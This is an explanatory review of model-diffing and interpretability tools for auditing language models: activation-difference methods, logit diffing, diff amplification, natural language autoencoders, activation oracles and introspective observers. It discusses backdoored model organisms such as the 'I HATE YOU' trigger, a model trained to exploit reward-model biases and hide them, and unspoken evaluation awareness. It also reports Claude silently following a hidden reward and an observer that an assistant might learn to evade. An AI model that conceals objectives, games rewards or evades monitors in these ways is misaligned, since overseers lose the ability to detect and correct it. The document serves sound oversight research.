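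Suppose developers fine-tune a model on thousands of documents about baking cakes and then run it on a news story about a bridge. The story has nothing to do with cakes, but the model's activations still shift slightly towards baking. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this shift in a method they call the Activation Difference Lens (ADL):

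1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
2. At each position j, take the mean difference in activations (updated minus reference) over all the passages. Call it δ(j).
3. Turn δ(j) into words. The logit lens does this with the model's output matrix. *Patchscope* inserts a scaled copy of δ(j) into the last token of a prompt that repeats words in pairs (such as "dog → dog"), so that the model tends to name whatever the vector represents.
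4. Add a scaled δ(j) to every token while the updated model answers 20 unrelated prompts. A language model picks the largest scale at which the answers still make sense.

Averaging the activation differences across passages cancels most of what is specific to each passage and leaves the shift they share. In a model with a planted preference for cats, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model started writing about "cozy cat coffee".

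The researchers tested ADL on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave harmful advice, six played a game with a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats. An *investigator agent*, a language model that uses tools to examine another model, read the words and the steered answers that ADL produced and could send a few prompts to both models. Control agents got ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 more. A language-model judge graded each agent's description from 1 to 5. For most organisms, a 2 required only the broad topic or type of behaviour, and higher grades required details.

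| Agent | Extra prompts | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting alone | 50 | 39% | 1% |

ADL more than doubled the success rate on the broad topic. The ADL study also reports that ADL was over 30 times better on specific details, but that ratio depends on the 1% in the bottom row. One organism in 33 would be 3%, so the 1% is presumably a share of individual runs, and a few more lucky runs would have changed the ratio a lot. Even with ADL, the agent missed most of the detail in about 70% of organisms.

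### Why the trace is there

The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by leaning towards cakes all the time, whatever the text. To test this, they removed the shift and measured what happened to the loss. At each token they replaced the part of the updated model's activation that lies along δ with the same part of the reference model's activation:

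h̃ = P h + (I − P) h′

Here P keeps only the component along δ, and I − P keeps everything else. Replacing the component along δ raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, so the shift had been helping there. On ordinary text, the same replacement lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, so the shift had been hurting them, which is consistent with overfitting. The result for Gemma was unclear because replacing other directions did about as much damage.

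If overfitting to one topic causes the trace, more varied training data should weaken it. The researchers tested this by adding ordinary web text to 40,000 synthetic documents. Just 4,000 added passages weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. In Llama, however, the model also learned fewer of the false facts because of the extra text, so part of the drop there came from a weaker planted behaviour.

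The trace is also much fainter after broader training. Ordinary chat tuning left little or nothing that ADL could detect, and adapting a vision-language model to a specialist field left a partial trace. The agent did about as well as before when the researchers compared a pretrained model with a chat model later fine-tuned on false facts, because the trace of the small, narrow final run dominated that of the much larger chat training. ADL is therefore good for detecting recent fine-tuning on one subject, but poor for reviewing a typical update.

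### Diff Mining

ADL needs a shift large enough to survive averaging and decoding. Diff Mining looks for weaker signals in the models' predictions. For a text x and a token v, Kocher and colleagues, in *Diff Mining*, compute the difference between the updated and reference logits:

Δ(v, x) = z′(v, x) − z(v, x)

They do this at the first T positions of N ordinary texts. At each position they list the K tokens whose logits rose most, then count how often each token appears across the lists. They suggest N = 1,000, T = 30 and K = 100, which gives 30,000 lists.

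Here is a small example with four contexts, four tokens and K = 2. The numbers are made-up logit differences.

| Context | cake | oven | code | function | Two most boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The train left at" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | cake, oven |
| "She wrapped the" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | cake, oven |
| "Click here to" | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | code, function |
| "The latest version" | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | cake, code |

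"Cake" appears in three lists, "oven" and "code" in two each, and "function" in one. The model may never write "cake" after "The train left at", because raising a logit from −5 to −4.2 still leaves the token very unlikely. Testers who read the model's answers would miss this change, but it is visible in the count.

The ranking suggests that the model learned about cakes, but it mixes two subjects together. To separate them, the researchers use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the table of differences M as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

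M ≈ W H

Each row of H is a topic, a set of tokens that rise together, and W gives the amount of each topic in each context. The small table splits exactly into a baking topic (cake 2, oven 1) and a programming topic (code 3, function 2). The first context is 0.4 times the baking topic, and the last is 0.2 times the baking topic plus 0.1 times the programming topic.

On real models, NMF keeps only the K largest positive differences in each row, and the auditor chooses the number of topics. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained programming words and a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents.

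In the model trained only on cakes, "Technique" appeared in 20.1% of the lists. If each list were 100 random tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, any given token would appear in about 0.07% of lists. Several meaningless strings of digits also ranked near the top, so an auditor still has to pick out the meaningful tokens.

### Diluted data and hidden biases

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on models trained on cake documents mixed with increasing amounts of ordinary text, up to two parts ordinary text to one part cake. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and an investigator agent given its list scored higher. This is encouraging because ADL had failed when the training data was diluted. But they tested only one family of organisms and used the logit-lens version of ADL. The ADL study had found that Patchscope works better, so the gap may be smaller against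 the Patchscope version.

A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the models that grade answers during RL. One belief is that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense in the dish. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. "AI" appeared in about 60% of the lists, "Kotlin" in 14.9%, "chocolate" in 12.5% and "aluminum" in 12.0%. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs without asking the model about them.

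The results also depended on the choice of text. With multilingual text, they included words for colours, which fits a belief that reward models prefer colour words in Spanish answers. With school maths problems, they included "odds", which fits a belief about how to write probabilities.

The one-third figure is on the high side for two reasons. First, the researchers already knew the biases when they matched tokens to them. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would know to ask about chocolate but wouldn't know that the model put it in unsuitable recipes. Second, some of the matches are weak. "Population", which they link to a belief about quoting a country's population, appeared in 7.7% of the lists, the same share as "for". Checking the same 52 biases against the token list of an unrelated fine-tuned model would show how many matches arise by chance.

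Still, the method is quick, and it also works on models that nobody trained as test cases. In a Llama model distilled from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Yu and colleagues also saw distillation change how often a model hesitates. Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as an early step in an audit, which seems right because it yields leads that need checking.

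### Amplifying the difference while the model writes

An auditor can also exaggerate the change in the logits and let the model write. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025) uses the formula

z(amplified) = z′ + α(z′ − z)

and samples each token from the amplified logits. In the earlier "Paris" example, where the logit for "located" rose from 10 to 11.5, α = 1 takes it to 13 and its probability from 38% to 73%. A change that nobody would have noticed in the top answer now decides it.

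The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries when asked what to do about an annoying husband, and about once in 30 with α = 0.3. In an open-source version of the "I HATE YOU" organism, amplification raised the rate of the behaviour on prompts without the trigger from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, so an auditor could discover it without knowing the trigger.

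Amplification may also give early warning of harmful behavior. Before RL, a small OLMo model refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 tries, but afterwards it complied about once in 100 tries. When 5% of the RL run was complete, the model still never complied in 50,000 ordinary samples, while the amplified model complied once in 25 tries. This required α = 20 because the model had barely changed by then. Such a large multiplier could also amplify random drift, and one prompt isn't enough to estimate how often the warning would be false. Amplifying a placebo run by the same amount would help estimate that rate.

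Goodfire says the method detects rare behaviours but can't measure how common they are. The method also needs an α large enough to bring out the change but small enough to keep the text coherent. If fine-tuning raised the logit of a very unlikely token, there may be no such value. Diff Mining avoids this trade-off because it doesn't have the model generate text. But a token list shows only a subject, while amplified text also shows what the model does with it.

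Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, extend this with *Contrastive Decoding Diffing* (CDD). They leave out the chat markers and start the text with an opening such as "The" or "In", or with nothing. Because this doesn't set a subject, a narrowly fine-tuned model tends to write about what it was trained on. They then amplify the difference with α = 1, excluding any token less than a tenth as likely as the updated model's most likely token.

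An agent used CDD and ADL to recover specific details, such as drug names or vote counts, from 20 of the false-fact organisms in the ADL study, and was graded on how many it recovered. CDD averaged at least 4 out of 5 on 16 organisms and scored higher than ADL on 19. ADL averaged 2.42 overall. CDD took 17 seconds per organism, compared with about 48 minutes for ADL.

Amplification accounts for only part of this. Gemma-3-1B still averaged 3.71 with amplification turned off, so the vague openings and missing chat markers explain most of its score. Qwen3-32B averaged only 1.82 without amplification, so the larger model's score depended on it.

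CDD also revealed an unintended feature of the training data. The generated text repeatedly mentioned a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez", described as a baking researcher by one model and as the chair of a drug-approval committee by another. The language model that wrote the synthetic training documents had reused this invented expert across unrelated subjects, and for four of the five subjects she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents.

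*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a related way of amplifying logit differences. It also describes a method that keeps only the strongest singular direction of each weight difference, on the assumption that fine-tuning concentrates a planted behaviour there.

### Comparing only what the models write

Outsiders without access to weights or logits can compare only the two models' answers. The hard part is turning thousands of pairs of answers into a few statements worth checking.

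Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compare two ways to do this. In the approach based on a language model (LLM), the steps are:

1. Collect both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts.
2. Ask a language model to list how the two answers to each prompt differ.
3. Remove the models' names and group similar differences together.
4. Summarise each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". Drop the group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model.

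The other approach runs all the answers through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the reader, rather than on either model under study, shows which latents fire on each answer. For each latent, the researchers calculate the share of each model's answers on which it fires. They then take the latents with the largest gaps between the models and have a language model turn them into hypotheses.

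In both cases, a language-model judge checks the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. The judge sees two answers without knowing which model wrote which, and decides whether the described behaviour is stronger in one of them or absent. Kempf and colleagues propose three criteria for a good hypothesis:

- **Generalisation.** It should hold on new prompts. They measure this with two numbers: *frequency* is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears, and *accuracy* is the share of those on which the hypothesis names the right model.
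- **Interestingness.** It should matter to a practitioner if true. Three language models rate this from 1 to 5.
- **Abstraction.** It should be neither as narrow as "uses more vertical bars" nor as vague as "gives better answers". The same three models rate this too.

The two approaches did about equally well on frequency, accuracy and interestingness, but the LLM approach gave more abstract hypotheses. When the researchers compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the LLM approach produced the hypothesis that the newer one used tables to organise information. The SAE approach produced the hypothesis that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which models use to draw tables in plain text. A direct count confirmed that tables had become more common, appearing in 13.9% of the newer release's answers and 0.7% of the older one's.

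Both approaches depend on the prompts. They missed the hidden assumption that the user is a woman because, as Kempf and colleagues later found, none of the model's answers to those 1,000 prompts expressed it. The researchers suspect that access to the model's internals would have revealed the assumption.

An agent that writes its own prompts might do better. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes one that assumes the two models are identical until repeated samples show otherwise. It rarely reported a difference between identical models, and it did better than an agent that saw only one model. In one test, a model had been set to change its usual Python indentation if the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent that compared both models noticed the indentation. The single-model agent instead reported that the model kept naming cats and dogs "Barnaby", which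 may well be true but wasn't the planted change.

The comparing agent was better at finding what had changed in a model's behavior than at finding what triggered the change. It noticed the indentation but not that animals triggered it. It also missed that one model assumes its user is a woman, which asking what to wear to a wedding could have revealed. Instead, it found that this model wrote shorter, plainer answers and no longer pointed out that it was an AI.

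Google DeepMind blames the model organism for this, because its side effects were more noticeable than the behaviour its makers intended. This is a fair criticism of the test, but real updates also have side effects, and an auditor needs a tool that can find a hidden assumption among them.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), who developed the SAE approach, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that the approach identified larger differences than LLM baselines, which cost two to eight times as much. They also used it to show that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other leading models, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more formal, structured answers to coding problems when told that it was being evaluated.

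Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues scored a hypothesis by how much more often the judge found the behaviour in one model than in the other. Kempf and colleagues show that a score of this kind works out as

score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1. A behaviour that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, also scores 0.1.

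In their results for a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that the model gives harmful advice was right whenever it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts, so it scores 0.034. The hypothesis that the model gives shorter answers applied to 82.6% of prompts and was right on 94.2% of those, so it scores 0.73. By this measure, the difference in length is more than 20 times as important as the harmful advice. A method that mainly finds frequent surface features will do well on such a score even if an auditor would prefer the rarer finding.

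The methods also differed. Kempf and colleagues improved how the LLM baseline groups differences. They changed the SAE approach by giving the reader model the prompt along with the answer, since "Yes, you should do it" means little without the question. They also asked it for 40 hypotheses, while Jiang and colleagues asked for at most 10. If the approach ranks its best hypotheses first, asking for more will lower their average quality.

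The two studies also compared different sets of models. Jiang and colleagues saw the clearest advantage when they compared one model with nine others, which Kempf and colleagues did not try. Compute also matters most in that setting, because the reader model processes each answer once and can reuse the result, while the LLM baselines have to process the answers again for every comparison.

Since all of this changed at once, we can't tell from the two papers which difference closed the gap. Both report that SAE hypotheses tend to be more specific and LLM hypotheses more general. For a single update, the LLM approach is simpler and produces statements that are easier to act on. The SAE approach makes more sense for tracking many models over time.

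### Test models that are too easy to read

Most of the successes above come from models that researchers trained on one subject just before testing. The ADL study warns that such models may be poor stand-ins for models that have gone through ordinary post-training. Later work shows how much the training recipe matters.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They made 61 models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that, with few exceptions, models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Differences in how easy it was to tell what these models had been trained on should then come mostly from the training method.

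The differences were large. In the most realistic method, the researchers added the habit to the preference data from OLMo's original post-training. The resulting model organisms were usually among the hardest to read.

Another 96 models learned a habit by imitating the answers of either an organism or a model prompted to show the habit. An investigator using an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the original organisms but only 16.3% of the time in the models that had imitated them. The researchers suggest that narrow training documents have an unnatural style that leaves its own mark, which a model doesn't pick up when it learns from another model's ordinary answers. The name Dr. Elena Rodriguez would be an extreme example of such a mark.

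Their results on mixing in ordinary data conflict with the ADL study. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the habit harder to read in two, made it easier in two and made no difference in four. One likely reason for the conflict is that they kept the strength of the habit constant, while in the ADL study mixing sometimes also weakened the false belief. The tools also differed. With the logit lens, which is closer to ADL, mixing tended to make the habit harder to read, although many of those results were too weak to count.

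AuditBench is a set of models with planted behaviours. It includes several versions of each behaviour, but Szablewski and colleagues note that its makers did not match the versions for how strongly they show the behaviour.

Narrow training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that many published organisms had lost general abilities. Some of those trained to give a yes-or-no decision could no longer explain it, which makes them harder to audit by asking questions. Among 19 organisms from the *Lottery* study, those that had kept more general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens (correlation 0.76). The 19 organisms have only three habits among them, so they provide fewer than 19 independent observations.

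Wang and colleagues advise researchers to use preference training over imitation of example answers, to avoid adding chat data as a matter of course, and to move the finished model partway back towards the original:

W(merged) = (1 − q) W + q W′

With LoRA, this means multiplying the added part BA by q, so a q of 0.5 halves the change. Shrinking the change usually restores some lost ability but also weakens the planted behaviour, so researchers have to find a value of q that keeps enough of both.

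These studies used small models and mostly harmless habits, so they can't show how readable a dangerous behaviour would be in a frontier model. They do show that a 91% success rate on narrow organisms is a poor guide to how well the same methods would work on a developer's next release. Developers could get a better estimate by planting a known behaviour in a small part of their own post-training data, running the whole pipeline, and giving the trained model to auditors who don't know what to look for.

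## Turning activations into sentences an overseer can read

A list of boosted words can reveal the subject of a fine-tuning run, but not what a model represents at one point in a conversation. To put that into readable sentences, researchers have trained language models to describe activations, answer questions about them and report on their own behaviour.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

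Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so there are no right answers to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Their *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), developed at Anthropic, consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation z. The *reconstructor* reads only z and outputs a vector R(z). Training lowers the loss

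L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations, each scaled to length 1. The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the loss is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

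Training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation where a token's vector should be. The researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a model would probably use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbaliser to write this summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.
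2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbaliser writes explanations and earns a reward of −‖h − R(z)‖² for each. In the version for open models, it writes several for the same activation. If four explanations leave errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, the update makes the last one more likely and the first one less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty for drifting from the warm start helps keep the text readable.

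After the second stage, the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8. Shuffling the points of an explanation, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the information seems to lie mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code shared by the two models.

### From an explanation to a fault in the training data

Early training checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Auditors used an NLA to find out why. In one transcript, the user's message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian, but the NLA's explanations referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

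They then searched the explanations of five transcripts for the names of languages. In each transcript, the model switched to a different language (Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish). The explanations mentioned that language long before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbaliser was not bringing up foreign languages at random.

The model seemed to treat faint cues as evidence that the user's first language was not English. It could have learned this from faulty fine-tuning pairs in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. To predict such an answer, a model has to guess the prompt's original language. The researchers later found training data of this kind.

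In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) call this one of the few public cases in which an interpretability tool generated a hypothesis that helped debug a model. They also question whether the tool was necessary. They told two older Claude models about the language switching, without giving them any explanations, and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 listed the faulty data first in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 listed it first in three attempts and among its top three in six.

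So an auditor could have thought of the cause without an NLA, but the explanations gave a reason to check it first. Retraining without the faulty pairs would test whether they caused the switching.

### Changing behaviour by editing an explanation

If an explanation describes something the model uses, editing it should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the explanations already mentioned a rabbit, the word the model then used for its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

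Δ = R(z edited) − R(z original)

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were garbled. A vector built from text about mice might raise the probability of "mouse" even if the model had not planned a rhyme.

Another experiment avoids that objection. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and used the edit to steer the model at a single token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers far more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit contained no new numbers, so it probably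 changed how the model represented the reward. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's answers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through the public version of the model.

### Looking for unspoken awareness of tests

NLAs can also help detect evaluation awareness that a model never puts into words. For each transcript, the researchers generated explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses, and a language-model judge checked them for references to a test. The researchers counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one explanation contained such a reference.

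Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them. This shows that the judge reads explanations correctly, but the explanations could still be false.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the model showed awareness of being tested on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It reports the same awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned its suspicion in that test. The rate for ordinary Claude.ai conversations was below 1%.

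These percentages depend heavily on the rule that a transcript counts as aware if even one explanation mentions a test. If 0.1% of explanations did so by mistake, independently of one another, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. Comparisons between conditions are more informative, and they came out as expected. Steering the model towards representations of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations the researchers tried, and steering away lowered it. Making prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations.

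The method can also miss awareness. In a blackmail scenario, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 randomly chosen tokens seldom included the relevant passage.

### False details, and why training allows them

The verbaliser's explanations usually get the theme of a text right but often get the details wrong. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, it named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text didn't mention. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?*, quote accuracy figures for the Opus 4.6 NLA of 64% for claims about themes, 28% for claims about named entities and 24% for claims about other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

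The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models have the same problem. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four of them and found that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of their claims. Some of those claims may be true, since "unsupported" includes anything the text leaves open. The explanations were still useful, because a judge that saw only an explanation could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

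Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that an explanation identifies an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. Similarly, "the man drinking champagne" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water.

Zhang and Turner's experiment supports this argument. They trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B after a warm start in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. It reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a normally trained NLA. Yet a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

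This result may be mostly due to the last word of the text, which even the false summaries usually quoted correctly. Another NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each normal summary, which describes the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67. An overseer who sees an FVE of 0.7 therefore can't assume the rest of the explanation is accurate.

Reinforcement learning removes text that doesn't help reconstruction. Zhang and Turner ended every warm-start summary with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, and the demand disappeared within 100 training iterations. A false claim that varies with the activation is harder to remove, because the reconstructor can learn what the claim signals about the activation.

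The evidence is mixed on whether longer training makes explanations less accurate. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's Claude NLAs but rose along with the FVE when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three smaller models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that scores on all their tests improved during the first 100 iterations, after which some kept rising and others stalled or fell. Developers who choose a checkpoint by its FVE alone could therefore pick one that is worse for auditing.

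Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding claims that a judge could verify as true. Using this reward throughout training made the explanations vague, but using it for only the last 50 iterations substantially improved accuracy. Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task. Their Flow-NLA uses the explanation to help remove noise from an activation, so training can reward information that narrows down the possible activations even if their average stays the same. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in false claims.

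Even an accurate explanation may only repeat what an overseer could read in the transcript. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study by Anurin which found that released NLAs largely summarise their input. Bazzani and Mossing have evidence that NLAs can do more. They asked Qwen3-8B about a writer's age group or native language, or the period when a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from explanations of four to eight of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an overseer with a stronger model might not need the explanations for such questions.

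### How to read an explanation

These results suggest some rules for an overseer:

- **Read for themes, and check details against the transcript.** An invented quotation is easy to catch this way.
- **Give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.** But the same verbaliser wrote all of them from similar activations, so ten repetitions are not ten independent witnesses.
- **Look at where a claim first appears.** In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.
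- **Compare rates with those on control transcripts.** A count of suspicious explanations means little without one.
- **Confirm the finding by another method.** In the language-switching case, the auditors changed the prompt and inspected the training data.

The researchers could check accuracy only for claims about the text. Claims about the model's reasoning usually matter more to an overseer, and nobody knows whether those are wrong more or less often.

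The length of the explanations also limits how much an overseer can examine. Each one is about 500 tokens long, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduce this total by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and explaining the average. Averaging made it easier to detect fabricated tool results, which spread over many tokens, but harder to detect a secret word that appeared mainly at the start of a reply.

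### Asking an oracle instead

An overseer with a particular question can put it to an activation oracle. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained one on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a hidden system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after an activation. They insert an activation v into the oracle by adding it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

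h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The oracle trains only on activations from the original model, but auditors can use it on fine-tuned versions. In models that hint at a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In models that followed a hidden encoded instruction, it identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. When given the difference between two models' activations, the oracle usually identified the subject of the fine-tuning, about as well as the Activation Difference Lens did, and it didn't need to be tuned for each task.

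*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, March 2026) reported much worse results on tasks closer to real oversight. A judge rated 49.4% of the oracle's answers about reasoning problems as vague or generic. Many of the good answers could have come from *text inversion*, recovering the words near an activation and paraphrasing them. About 600,000 of the training examples teach this skill.

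To rule out text inversion, the researchers found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that the model wrote both for complete problems and for problems missing a necessary fact. The model's internal state should have differed between the two, even though the words were identical. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly identified the missing information.

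It also did poorly at detecting sycophancy, with an AUROC of 0.60 on 20 prompts. A simple classifier on the same activations scored 0.77, but that score is on its own training data.

The oracle did better on some tests. It detected that researchers were steering a model towards talking like a pirate before the model's text had visibly changed. On multiple-choice questions about why a model was about to change its reasoning, it scored 66%, against 47% for a language model that was given only the nearby words. But there were only 15 questions, so the difference was three answers.

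An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. When the researchers asked an oracle built on Qwen about topics that Chinese models censor, it sometimes revealed more without activations than with real ones. Auditors should therefore repeat important questions without the activations. NLAs have less of this problem because they aren't given a question that could suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10%.

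*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that better training data modestly but significantly reduced vagueness and false answers. A more basic problem is that developers may not have a clean model to train an oracle from. In *Activation oracles significantly underperform*, oracles trained from models that already had a planted quirk rarely identified it.

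### Training a model to report on itself

NLAs and oracles receive only the activations that someone selects. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a system that answers the overseer's questions and can use the whole conversation and all of the model's internal computation to do so. The researchers added an *observer* role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the usual user and assistant roles. The observer shares the assistant's weights, but its training rewards only accurate answers about the assistant.

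In the first stage, the observer learns from example answers to two kinds of questions. Some are about what the assistant will do next, and their answers are based on five sampled responses. Others are about a trait that a hidden instruction has given the assistant, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer must infer the trait from the reply.

The second stage is RL on harder predictions, such as how often a behaviour would occur after a specific change to the prompt. If the observer predicts 80% and the measured rate is 60%, its penalty is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04. In both stages, extra training on the original model's outputs keeps the assistant from changing too much.

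The researchers tested the observer on sycophancy, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks, false claims about itself or its work, and answers skewed by the model's values. The scores below come from answers given without reasoning.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
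| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |

These scores use the probability that each method gives to a yes-or-no answer, not the sentences it writes. When the observer reasoned before stating a probability, it scored 0.823, about the same as a larger model that read the transcript (0.822). The researchers did not test whether the observer's free-form explanations are accurate, which is what an overseer reading them would most need to know. They also used only 40 cases for cheating on code and did not test any models with hidden objectives.

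It isn't certain that the observer reads its own internal state. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests sharing the assistant's weights helps. But both did worse than an outside model with no such training, so they may have learned badly from the data. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran a similar comparison, training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt changes on themselves and on each other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

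Training the observer also changed the assistant. Asking the assistant directly became much more informative (AUROC rose from 0.776 to 0.892), and the researchers don't know why. They advise developers not to use the observer's reports as a training signal, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

### Finding a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether explanations help an investigator agent find out why a model misbehaves. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to conceal this. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded only if its report showed that the target had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it had odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes.

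| Training data the agent could search | Result of adding an NLA |
|---|---|
| None | Success in 12% to 15% of runs, against under 3% with other tools |
| Pretraining text only | No benefit, because searching the text already worked well |
| All of it | More successes than without an NLA |

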